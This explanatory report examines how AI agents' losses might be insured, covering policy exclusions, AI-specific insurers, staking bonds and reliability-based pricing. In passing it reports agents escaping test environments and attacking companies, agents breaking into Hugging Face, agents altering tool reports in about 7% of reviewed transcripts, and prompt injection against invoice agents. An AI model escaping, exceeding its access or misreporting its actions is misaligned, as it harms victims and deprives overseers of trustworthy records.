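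Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, fits the bakery's claim best, because it pays when a mistake in a firm's services costs a client money. The law firm Fenwick notes that the version for technology companies could cover liability for software errors. However, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that these policies often exclude AI that a company has built in-house, or provide too little cover for it. The invoice firm rents its language model but built the rest of the agent, so it may be unclear whether such an exclusion applies.

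Cyber insurance mostly pays for the consequences of a security breach. *Social engineering fraud*, a webcast summary from the insurance broker Lockton, describes a hacker who breaks into a company's systems and diverts a payment. The company's cyber policy would pay investigators to find out what else the hacker had accessed, and its crime policy would replace the money. The bakery's fraudster only sent an email, so a cyber insurer could argue that there was no breach to investigate.

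Because the stolen money belonged to the bakery, the bakery would need its own crime policy. Insurers designed this cover for deceived employees, and a court might not accept that a fraudster can deceive software in the same sense. Chubb, a large insurer, suggests that brokers ask whether an exclusion for an "authorised instruction" could block a claim. That exclusion might apply here, because the bakery authorised the agent to make payments. Even if the crime insurer paid, it could usually try to recover the money from the invoice firm, so the firm would still need its own liability cover.

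Directors' insurance might pay if investors sued the invoice firm's executives for exaggerating the agent's reliability, though not if the executives had knowingly lied. It would not normally pay a client's claim for lost money.

Chubb expects disputes over which policy should cover a loss, since one incident can involve several policies. The invoice firm could therefore spend months dealing with two or three insurers that each think another should pay.

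### The new exclusions

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, recalls that about twenty years ago insurers realised that ordinary policies were covering cyber losses nobody had priced, so they added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. Lyons sees the same pattern unfolding faster with AI, and thinks insurers have good reason to worry about repeated errors. For example, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could approve a whole defective batch and cause thousands of identical claims.

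The Insurance Services Office published standard exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, for use from January 2026. They are endorsements, or amendments that an insurer can choose to attach to a policy. Three have attracted the most interest, according to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI.
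- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, which plainly includes language models. The phrase "arising out of" is harder to apply. If a bakery customer reacts to nuts in flour that an agent ordered, the injury may also be due to a supplier's poor label and a baker who didn't read it. An insurer using CG 40 47 could refuse to pay because the agent ordered the flour, while the bakery could blame the label. Lyons expects many disputes of this kind.

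These forms would make little difference to the stolen $60,000, since general liability insurance would probably not have covered the loss anyway. An exclusion from W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, is a much bigger problem for the invoice firm because Berkley wrote it for professional liability and directors' policies. The exclusion, which Berkley calls "absolute", rules out claims based on the use, deployment or development of AI. According to Policyholder Pulse, it also rules out claims based on statements about AI, breaches of AI laws, and demands to investigate or monitor AI risks. Berkley's definition of AI isn't limited to systems that generate content, so it could include much older software.

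Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes wording that applies to AI used "by any person or entity", which, read literally, includes the fraudster. If a criminal used a chatbot to write the forged email, Berkley could try to refuse a claim against a bookkeeper who had paid the bill by hand. A court might reject so broad a reading, but the policyholder would have to pay a lawyer to challenge the refusal.

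Many other insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 insurance groups, some of which have not put the exclusions into use. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The number of records overstates the number of separate decisions, because an insurer that files the same form in 40 states can create 40 records. It also doesn't show how many customers have an exclusion in their policies.

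Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all sought permission to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. AIG also filed generative AI exclusions but is not known to have used them. It said in November 2025 that it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*.

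Some people in the industry think broad AI exclusions are a mistake. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Phillips objects that an insurer could refuse a claim because an AI tool was involved, even when human error was the main cause. The objection is sound, although brokers have an interest in policies that are easy to sell. Most business software now includes some AI, so a broad enough exclusion could remove much of the cover a customer thought it had bought.

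An operator can lose cover this way without deciding to, because an insurer may add an endorsement at a routine renewal. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says that most companies have not bought AI policies and that many have lost AI cover anyway. Kenneally's company sells evidence to help insurers price AI risks, so it would benefit if insurers stopped excluding them. Leung and colleagues advise companies to ask each insurer to explicitly include or exclude AI in the policy. The insurer may choose to exclude it, but the operator will then know before a loss occurs.

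### When an agent causes a loss without an intruder

By August 2026, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked companies. Most cyber policies assume that a loss begins with a security event, such as unauthorized access, but an agent can cause a loss using access its owner gave it.

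Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of the AI insurance company Armilla, expects cyber policies to cover some losses that agents cause. He thinks the hardest cases to fit into those policies are those that resemble a hack but involve no hacker. For example, a company might let an agent into its network to repair security weaknesses, and the agent could exploit one of them, move through the network and expose private data. The company would have the same costs as after a hack, but there would perhaps have been no unauthorised access at the start.

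Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE regards AI as amplifying existing cyber risks, and still covers conventional cyber incidents that AI helped to cause. Beazley is developing new cover because customers want AI risks included in broad cyber policies. QBE's approach would help the bakery if its agent had let a hacker into the accounts system, but it would be less useful for the forged email, because no conventional cyber incident followed.

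Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Suppose the bakery's agent pays a $40,000 bill a month early to earn a 2% discount, which leaves the bakery unable to pay its staff. Neither a cyber policy nor a professional liability policy might cover the loss. The cyber insurer may say that this was not a cyber event, and the professional liability insurer may say that nobody made an error, because the operator built the agent to take discounts.

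Insurers may also begin to treat agents that spend money as a separate kind of risk. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports Lockton's warning that autonomous transactions could change how insurers assess and price risk, as human safeguards become less effective. The invoice firm's phone calls to suppliers are one such safeguard, but they protect the bakery only if the agent waits for the answer before it pays. An insurer could reasonably charge more for an agent that doesn't wait.

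### Policies written for AI

The oldest product that explicitly covers AI is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018. The operator guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. According to Leung and colleagues, the price depends on how much customers use the system, and each guarantee has its own limit. aiSure mainly addresses model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because the data it receives no longer resembles the data it was trained on.

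A performance guarantee can fail to cover the loss a client cares about most. Suppose the invoice firm guarantees that at least 99% of the bakery's payments each year will go to the right account. The bakery makes 1,500 payments, and eight weekly flour bills of $7,500 go to the fraudster. The error rate is about 0.5%, so the firm has met its guarantee and the bakery gets nothing for the $60,000 it lost. To cover such a loss, the firm would have to base its guarantee on money lost, which would be harder to price because payments vary so much in size.

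Liability policies are closer to what the invoice firm needs. Armilla launched one in April 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace known for unusual risks. It covers liability for model errors and agent failures, and Armilla raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, offers up to $50 million. It advertises cover for false statements by agents, infringement of intellectual property and data leaks, and ties cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. In February 2026 it arranged a policy for ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents.

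Either limit would be enough if a flaw let fraudsters take $10 million from the invoice firm's clients. But these are maximums, and a start-up may not be able to afford that much cover or persuade an insurer to provide it. Smaller companies have other choices. Testudo, a Lloyd's-backed company, began insuring mid-sized firms in January 2026, and HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses that March.

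Not every specialist insurer will cover a language model. Mosaic sells cover for some AI-enhanced software, but it has declined to insure the risks of models such as ChatGPT and called their outputs "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware. This refusal is consistent with Mosaic's participation in Munich Re's programme, because an insurer can measure how often a system that does one narrow task is right, while a general model can fail in ways that nobody thought to measure.

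Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, companies that choose customers and write policies on behalf of insurers, who pay the claims. A managing general agent usually earns commission, so it may lose less from a bad customer than the insurer does, unless its pay also depends on the claims. An operator's clients would benefit from knowing how the insurer pays the managing general agent.

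Several of the new products are also surplus-lines policies, which American states regulate less closely than ordinary ones. If the insurer fails, surplus-lines policyholders generally cannot turn to the state guarantee funds that usually cover ordinary policyholders. Rosanes reports that building contractors who lost AI cover had no ordinary policy to replace it.

### How the market divides AI risk

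Leung and colleagues checked 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 threats, from false statements to hijacked agents, to see which AI losses insurers say they will cover. Three people independently judged from public materials in May 2026 whether each one covered each threat, excluded it or left the matter unclear.

| Product | Main subject | Threats it appears to cover, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
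| AIUC | Failures by agents | 44 |
| Coalition's AI endorsement | Cyber incidents involving AI | 41 |
| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures | 30 |
| Testudo | AI liability of mid-sized firms | 22 |
| Apollo ibott | Autonomous systems | 16 |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Poor performance | 12 |

The high totals partly reflect broad advertising. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it or used a general phrase, such as "agent failure", that seemed to include it. They did not read the contracts, and they warn that totals based on the contracts would be much lower. Munich Re's 12 covered threats may be worth more to a buyer than a longer list, because a measured drop in performance is easier to prove than an "agent failure".

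The 26 products and exclusions allow 1,430 combinations, and insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of them. About 53% of these positions were offers of cover, 28% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. A majority of offers is unsurprising, because the researchers chose 14 products that offer AI cover, six older kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. The count also gives a start-up's offer the same weight as a policy from one of the world's largest insurers. The 53% figure therefore does not mean that insurers cover half of AI risk.

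Insurers specialise by type of loss. Munich Re concentrates on drift, Armilla and the insurers Chaucer and Hiscox on false output, and Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC on intellectual property. Coalition sells help with deepfakes, which are faked recordings or images of real people. An operator therefore has to find cover for the particular way its agent could fail. It also has to check what the policy pays for, because a deepfake policy may cover the response to a faked video call but leave the stolen money to a crime policy.

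The exclusions vary just as much. Leung and colleagues judged that Berkley's absolute exclusion removed cover for 39 of the 55 threats, while the Insurance Services Office forms clearly removed cover for only three. They expect those forms to exclude more in practice, because courts could read "arising out of" broadly.

One of the unclear threats is especially relevant to an invoice agent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document for an agent to follow. This is most dangerous when the agent can read private data, receives material from outsiders and can send information out. A typical invoice agent reads the client's accounts, opens emails from strangers and replies to suppliers. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covers or excludes this combination, although several cover the attacks it makes possible. They recommend removing one of the three abilities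 before looking for insurance. The invoice firm could stop its agent from sending emails, for instance, but the agent would still have to make payments.

### Few claims and few buyers

As of May 2026, no seller of affirmative AI cover had published a record of its claims. Armilla and AIUC had been selling policies for less than two years, and Munich Re, which has sold them for longer, does not publish separate figures for aiSure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often or how much these policies pay, or whether insured agents cause fewer losses. An insurer may offer a low price because it has found a safe operator, or only because it wants customers.

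Public reports of AI failures are a partial substitute. A companion study that Leung and colleagues describe compared the 55 threats with 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products appeared to cover model drift, which caused none of the recorded incidents. Only three appeared to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers may be choosing what to cover more by what they can measure than by what customers need. But drift is slow, and a company may never notice or report it, so its absence from the records doesn't show that it is harmless.

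Demand is also uncertain, despite the survey of business leaders that Trout and colleagues cited. Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, finds that businesses recognise the risk but are harder to persuade when the discussion turns to possible losses and budgets (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). If most operators wait for a large loss before they buy, insurers will have few claims to learn from, and their early prices will remain largely guesswork.

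## Could each agent or task carry its own bond?

Today's policies cover a firm for whatever its agents do over a year. A bond could instead guarantee one agent, or even one job. Most designs for such bonds come from researchers and developers who want agents to hire and pay other agents without knowing who runs them. These designs usually hold the money in a smart contract, a program that releases it when certain conditions are met. The program runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

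### Paying only for accepted work

The simplest design is escrow, in which a third party holds the fee until the work is done. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for this on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Suppose a client wants an agent to design a logo for $500. The client describes the job, sets a deadline, names an evaluator and pays the $500 into a smart contract. The agent then submits a logo. If the evaluator accepts it, the contract pays the agent's operator. If the evaluator rejects it, the client gets the money back. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. The documentation for one software kit, *erc8183 0.5.0* (docs.rs), lists a live contract of this kind on the Monad blockchain, but the listing doesn't show that anyone uses it.

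### A deposit the operator can lose

With escrow, the operator risks only its fee. With staking, it also deposits money of its own, and it loses some of that money if someone proves that the agent broke a rule. Developers call the loss slashing. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built such a system. Despite its name, it works more like a cash bond than insurance, because the operator puts up all the money. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

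1. The invoice firm makes a promise that a computer can check, such as "no payments to accounts the bakery hasn't approved". It deposits $50,000 and sets a payout of $5,000 for a broken promise.
2. Software around the agent records each action and sends the bakery a signed digital fingerprint of the record, which would expose any later change.
3. If the bakery notices a forbidden payment, it files a claim and posts a small bond of its own.
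4. The firm has three days to give the record to an independent verifier. If it misses the deadline or has altered the record, the bakery wins.
5. Otherwise the verifier checks the record against the promise. The bakery receives either $5,000 and its bond back, or nothing, in which case the firm keeps the bond.

The researchers tried 16 claims on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum, where recording a session cost less than one cent. This shows that the system runs, but not that operators would put large sums into it.

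Clients also need a way to tell which agent a deposit belongs to. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries, for agents' identities, clients' feedback and the results of independent checks. The registry of checks is meant to support stakes. A checker could, for example, stake money and run the agent's job again. ERC-8004 holds no deposits and leaves penalties to the checking services. It went live in January 2026, but by mid-May Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, had found no working registry of checks on the three blockchains they studied.

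### A surety for one agent in one role

A careful start-up may not have $50,000 to lock away. In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) propose that an insurer post the stake in return for a premium. The insurer examines the agent, gets access to its private logs and posts at least as much as the largest loss it covers. A client who suffers a loss files a claim with the insurer. If the insurer refuses to pay, the client can take the dispute to a verifier. Each side then posts a bond, and the loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

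The operator loses only a deductible in this design, whereas a surety would bill it for the whole claim. Hu and Chen show that honesty is more profitable than misconduct if the deductible plus the value of future business exceeds the gain from misconduct. Their proof assumes that everyone is rational and the verifier never makes a mistake. If misconduct often went unnoticed, the operator would need more at stake, as in the bond-size rule.

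What a guarantee costs depends heavily on the agent's role. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had achieved this on 41.3% of projects. Suppose a surety promised a full refund whenever such an agent failed on a $500 project. It would expect to pay out

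0.587 × $500 ≈ $293

per project, while the usual maximum premium of 3% would bring in $15. No surety would write this bond for all such projects. It could demand repayment from the operator, but the operator would then keep an average of only $207 per project. Escrow would leave the operator with the same amount, without a surety's fee.

If the agent only matches invoices with orders and fails on 1% of $500 jobs, the expected payout falls to $5 on each job, and a 3% premium leaves $10 for expenses and profit. A surety that spent $5,000 examining the agent would need 500 jobs to recover that cost. Examining an agent once for a role therefore makes more sense than writing a separate bond for each task. Xu and colleagues also conclude that cover should attach to a role with fixed tasks and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent doesn't produce comparable records for setting a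 price.

At least one company, the start-up Klaimee, advertises something similar, a "financial guarantee" for AI agents, along with liability insurance and a risk evaluation. It offers all three in under 24 hours, which leaves little time to watch an agent at work.

### Who decides that the agent failed

ERC-8183 lets the client act as evaluator, so a dishonest client could reject a good logo and use it anyway. An evaluator friendly with the operator could accept a bad logo. In a forum thread on *ERC-8183*, a developer suggests that evaluators post their own stakes and be assigned partly at random. This would make collusion harder, but someone would still have to decide when an evaluator had judged badly.

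Pure computation is easier to judge. In a forum thread on *ERC-8004*, the developer of a system called AgentChain describes how two parties who disagree about a result can narrow the dispute to a single step. For a program with 4 billion steps, this takes 11 rounds. The method can prove that a program ran correctly, but not that a logo is good.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept only promises that a computer can check, which rules out matters of taste. Even so, their system detected a violation in only 63.6% of the test runs that contained one. It caught 93% of successful attacks in which someone had planted instructions for the agent, but only 18% of the runs in which customer-service agents broke company policy. Much of the evidence in those customer-service runs was in ordinary conversation, such as a customer's consent to a change. When the researchers made the agents record consent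 and similar facts in a fixed format, detection in the customer-service tests rose to 60%.

False alarms are a bigger problem for an agent that rarely fails. The system wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean runs. In one, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife, whose address was in his message but not on the approved list. At these rates, if an agent broke its promise in 10 of 1,000 runs, the system would flag about 6 real violations and 66 clean runs, so most payouts would go to clients with no valid claim. But the false-alarm rate varied a lot between tests, and was only 1 in 53 for customer-service agents. An operator would need to test each promise before putting money behind it.

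A client could also cheat by tricking the agent into breaking a promise and then collecting the payout. The researchers accept this risk because they think an agent should resist such tricks. An operator could pose as a client, trigger a violation and recover its own deposit before the real victims claim.

The agent may also interfere with the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. A verifier therefore needs records that the agent can't edit.

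Other designs pay a claim automatically unless someone challenges it. In a system by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, the claimant posts a bond, and a challenger who proves the claim false wins it. Let *b* be each side's bond, *c* the cost of inspecting the evidence and *q* the chance that the claim is false. If both bonds are equal, a challenge is worthwhile when

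*qb* − (1 − *q*)*b* − *c* > 0, or *q* > (1 + *c*/*b*)/2.

With a $100 bond and a $10 inspection, a challenger must be more than 55% sure that the claim is false. With a $10 bond, even certainty isn't enough, because winning would cover only the inspection. Small false claims may therefore go unchallenged unless the operator pays someone to look for them.

### When the loss is larger than the fee

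If the bakery pays $1,000 a month for its invoice agent, two months' fees would cover about 3% of the stolen $60,000. Contracts with model providers can leave a similar gap. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

In one ERC-8183 example, a client gives an agent money to exchange for another digital currency. The contract holds the agent's fee but forwards the client's money to the operator at the start. If the operator never delivers, the client can recover the fee, but the example has no step for recovering the money.

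*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by treating the fee and the client's money separately. Three of the seven authors work for companies that build payment systems for agents. In the paper's example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The $2 fee stays in escrow, while an underwriter guarantees the $10 for a premium of 20 cents and requires the operator to post $1 as collateral. If the agent loses the full $10, the collateral covers $1 and the underwriter pays $9. Ignoring expenses, the underwriter breaks even if this happens in about 2.2% of exchanges. This protects the client much better than escrow alone, provided the underwriter has estimated the risk correctly.

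Bindschaedler and colleagues limit their bond to damage that the parties can measure and cap in advance. If an agent deletes too many database records, the system first restores a backup, and the bond then pays for whatever is still missing. The bond excludes data leaks and irreversible payments, so it might have helped Jason Lemkin after Replit's agent deleted a database, but not the bakery. In a simulated database test, the bond reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points, as did a conventional escrow company applying the same rules. The advantage of using a blockchain was that neither the operator nor an escrow company could refuse to pay.

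A deposit can also run out when many clients share it. The invoice firm's $50,000 would cover ten payouts of $5,000. If one flaw broke the promise to 30 clients, the first ten to claim would be paid and the other 20 would have to wait for the firm to add money. Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme prevents this by refusing new work unless the deposit covers every open job, but this ties up far more of the operator's money.

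### Starting again under a new name

An operator may lose little by abandoning an agent with a bad record if it can register another cheaply. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. Suppose an operator handles $10,000 of clients' money a month and earns a 2% fee, or $200. If it stole the $10,000 and spent $500 on a new identity, it would gain $9,500, almost four years of fees. A better reputation gives the operator more future income to lose, but it also attracts more money to steal.

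A stake makes theft less attractive, but it costs honest operators money too. If locking up money costs 1% a month, the model implies that the operator needs a stake of at least

($10,000 − $200 − $500) / 0.99 ≈ $9,400

before honest work pays more than theft in the current month. That stake would cost an honest operator $94 a month, almost half its income. The operator's future business would reduce the stake it needs, but only if clients could recognise it under a new name.

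The first months of ERC-8004 suggest that an online identity may be worth little. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers looked like coordinated fake accounts, and building or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. The identities are also transferable tokens, so an operator could sell one with a good record. Even without a sale, the agent behind an identity can change. In another forum thread on *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objects that the identity doesn't specify which language model the agent uses.

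A conventional surety can avoid much of this by bonding the company that runs the agent and requiring its owners to sign the indemnity agreement. Renaming the agent would not release them from it. The bond could also name the model and permissions it covers, and require the surety's approval for changes. The owners would lose the anonymity that many blockchain developers want, but a bakery that gives an agent access to its bank account has little reason to want an anonymous operator.

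### Can a stake influence the agent itself?

Researchers differ on whose behaviour a stake is supposed to change. In Hu and Chen's model, the agent weighs the gain from misconduct against its deductible and future business. Gatta and colleagues also model the agent as making this choice, but they trace the problem to whoever controls the agent and can escape the consequences. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues expect the stake to motivate the operator, and assume that the agent may break rules anyway. Hua, Peng and colleagues separate technical safeguards, which make failure less likely, from payment rules, which decide who bears the loss.

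Since an agent owns nothing, a stake works mainly through its owner. An operator could still tell its agent that a wrong payment costs $5,000, which might make some models more careful. Hu and Chen say researchers still need to measure how insurance affects misbehaviour. But an agent that believes a forged email is genuine would not realise that the stake was at risk.

Slashing also works less well for agents than for blockchains, which use it to penalize owners whose computers break exact rules. A careful owner can run software that follows those rules. But *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that an agent's reasoning is probabilistic and depends on context. Slashing an agent's stake will therefore sometimes punish an owner who took every sensible precaution.

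The owner has most control over the promises that a computer can check. If software can tell afterwards that a payment went to an unapproved account, it can usually block the payment beforehand. The invoice firm should block such payments whether or not it has posted a bond. The bond would still give the bakery some assurance that the block exists and that the firm won't quietly remove it.

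## Can an underwriter measure how reliable an AI agent is?

A software block can stop the invoice agent from paying an account the bakery hasn't approved, but the agent could still pay a bill twice or read $1,250 as $12,500. An insurer that covers such mistakes needs to know how often they happen and what they cost. A car insurer would look up past claims, but insurers of AI agents have few, and claims involving last year's models may be a poor guide to this year's.

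### A price without past claims

Trout and colleagues propose this formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure each time the agent acts, and exposure is the number of times it acts in a year. The product of the three is the expected loss for the year. Suppose the invoice agent makes a million payments a year for all its clients, one payment in 100,000 goes wrong, and each failure costs $5,000. The expected loss is 10 failures at $5,000 each, or $50,000.

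The other terms adjust this figure. "System" covers features of the agent, such as how much it can do without a human's approval. The insurer might multiply by 0.8 because an employee phones suppliers about new bank details. "Sector" reflects the kind of work, and the insurer might multiply by 1.3 because mistakes with money tend to cost more than mistakes in a stockroom. "Accumulation" covers the chance that one cause produces many claims at once, and the insurer might multiply by 1.2 for it. The result is $62,400. Dividing by 0.9 to leave the insurer a 10% profit gives a premium of about $69,000.

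Trout and colleagues don't give values for these adjustments, and an insurer could easily count the same thing twice. If the testers measured the failure rate with the phone calls in place, the calls have already lowered the probability, and the insurer shouldn't also give a discount for them. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, which would be high if experts had to examine each agent by hand.

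### Tests in place of claims

Trout and colleagues recommend performance evaluations to estimate how often an agent fails. These run the agent on realistic work and count its failures. They recommend red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, to find out how bad a failure could be. A tester might send the invoice agent forged bills and see how much money it can be tricked into paying. If several agents work together, testers can also feed false information to one and see whether the others catch it. Benchmarks, standard tests run on many models, are useful for comparing models but less useful for assessing a particular firm's agent.

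Insurers can use records of human mistakes to estimate what some of an agent's mistakes will cost. A payment to the wrong account, for example, costs a bakery the same whether an agent or a bookkeeper sent it. But these records are a much worse guide to how often an agent will make such mistakes.

Tests have an advantage over claims because they measure the current version of one particular agent. Two firms can rent the same model and have very different failure rates, since each firm chooses its agent's instructions, permissions and checks. Pricing by inspection also has a precedent in nuclear insurance, where insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, according to Trout and colleagues.

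Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which sells this kind of cover. That is a reason to check the statistics behind the approach.

### What 3,000 clean payments can show

Suppose a tester gives the invoice agent 3,000 realistic invoices and it pays every one correctly. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If *p* is the chance of failure on each payment, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is

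(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent that fails on 0.1% of payments would complete 3,000 of them without a mistake about 5% of the time. If a tester sees no failures in 3,000 payments, they can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1% by the usual 95% standard. More generally, after a large number *n* of trials without a failure, the tester can rule out rates above about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

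At a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes a million payments a year would fail 1,000 times. If each failure cost $5,000, the total would be $5 million a year, or $5 per payment. If the true rate were one in 100,000, failures would cost $50,000 a year, or five cents per payment. The invoice firm could easily add five cents to its price, but few clients would pay an extra $5 to have a bill paid. The same clean test is consistent with both rates, so an underwriter can't tell from it whether the product is viable.

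An insurer would normally base its price on its best estimate of the failure rate, not the worst rate it can't rule out. If it initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, its best estimate after 3,000 payments without a failure is about one in 3,000, and the expected loss is still $1.7 million. An insurer that initially assumes a lower failure rate will charge less, but its price will then depend more on that assumption than on the test.

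Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. An agent with exactly that rate would fail about three times on average in that many trials, and would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, an agent needs a failure rate well below one in 100,000.

Running 300,000 trials of a software agent may be affordable. At 10 cents each, they would cost $30,000. It is harder to collect 300,000 realistic invoices and determine the correct response to each. Thousands of copies of one invoice with different dates would add little, because an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest. The firm could instead run the agent on invoices that employees have already paid, without letting it send money, and investigate each case where the agent and the employees disagree.

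Testers can also concentrate on the dangerous cases. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 is a forgery, and the agent makes mistakes only on forgeries. To keep its overall failure rate to one in 100,000, it can pay no more than 2% of the forgeries. By the rule of three, testers can show this if the agent handles 150 forged invoices without a mistake. With the usual mix of invoices, they would need 300,000.

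This saves a lot of work, but the insurer has to know how common forgeries are and what future ones will look like, and fraudsters change their methods as they learn. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with AIUC's founders, the host describes research in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they tried. A fraudster who finds an invoice that fools the agent can send it to every client, so the 150 past forgeries may reveal little about future losses.

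### Fewer incidents for each use

Underwriters can also estimate risk from public records of AI failures. AIUC combined media reports, lawsuits and AI companies' own disclosures into an index of incidents. It compared this with an index of AI use, based on figures such as user numbers and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about four and a half times each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period.

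To check that no single source produced this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two sources left out at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. But every version combines incidents that have little in common. The index includes banned accounts and reports of child abuse material, neither of which reveals much about whether an agent will pay the right supplier. Companies also rarely publicise mistakes inside their own businesses, so the failures that matter most to the invoice firm's insurer are the most likely to be missing.

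The only comparison within one company gives a much weaker result. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at catching misuse, which would hide some of the improvement. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

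An insurer's payouts also depend on the total number of failures, not just the rate per use. In the AIUC index, incidents still almost quadrupled over the two years because use grew so quickly. The largest losses may be growing too. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline a few hundred dollars, while a Minnesota solar company has sued Google over AI search results it blames for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Insurers therefore have good reason to base premiums on how much a firm uses its agent, but the index doesn't justify an 80% discount.

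### Pricing from an agent's activity log

Xu and colleagues try to estimate risk from what an agent does during a job. Their method first sorts the actions in the agent's log into types, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money and deleting. It then scores each action on five features:

- how hard the action is to reverse
- how many files, records or people it could affect
- how uncertain the agent seems to be
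- when in the job it happens
- how easily the log could prove that the agent caused a loss

The first score multiplies the others, so an action that changes nothing, such as reading an invoice, adds no risk. The method combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions, so one dangerous step counts even in a long and otherwise harmless job. It converts the result into a chance of failure and estimates the cost from the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit. Fixed rules produce every number, so a customer or claims adjuster can see how a price was calculated.

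In one example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a company's live database. Six of its ten actions only search or read files. The database update accounts for nearly all the risk, because the agent overwrites real records without a trial run. The method estimates a 22% chance of failure with $29,200 at stake, for an expected loss of $6,453. A large charge for severe losses brings the premium to $12,324. Nobody would sensibly pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one job, so the price is more useful as a warning to do the trial run first.

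Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs. The average pricing error was about $17,700 per job when every customer paid the same price, and $569 when prices were based on the logs. But the simulation made accurate pricing much easier than it would be in practice. It gave each job a true chance of failure, then produced most of the log's risk scores by adding small random errors to that number, so the method was largely recovering a number the researchers had already put into the logs.

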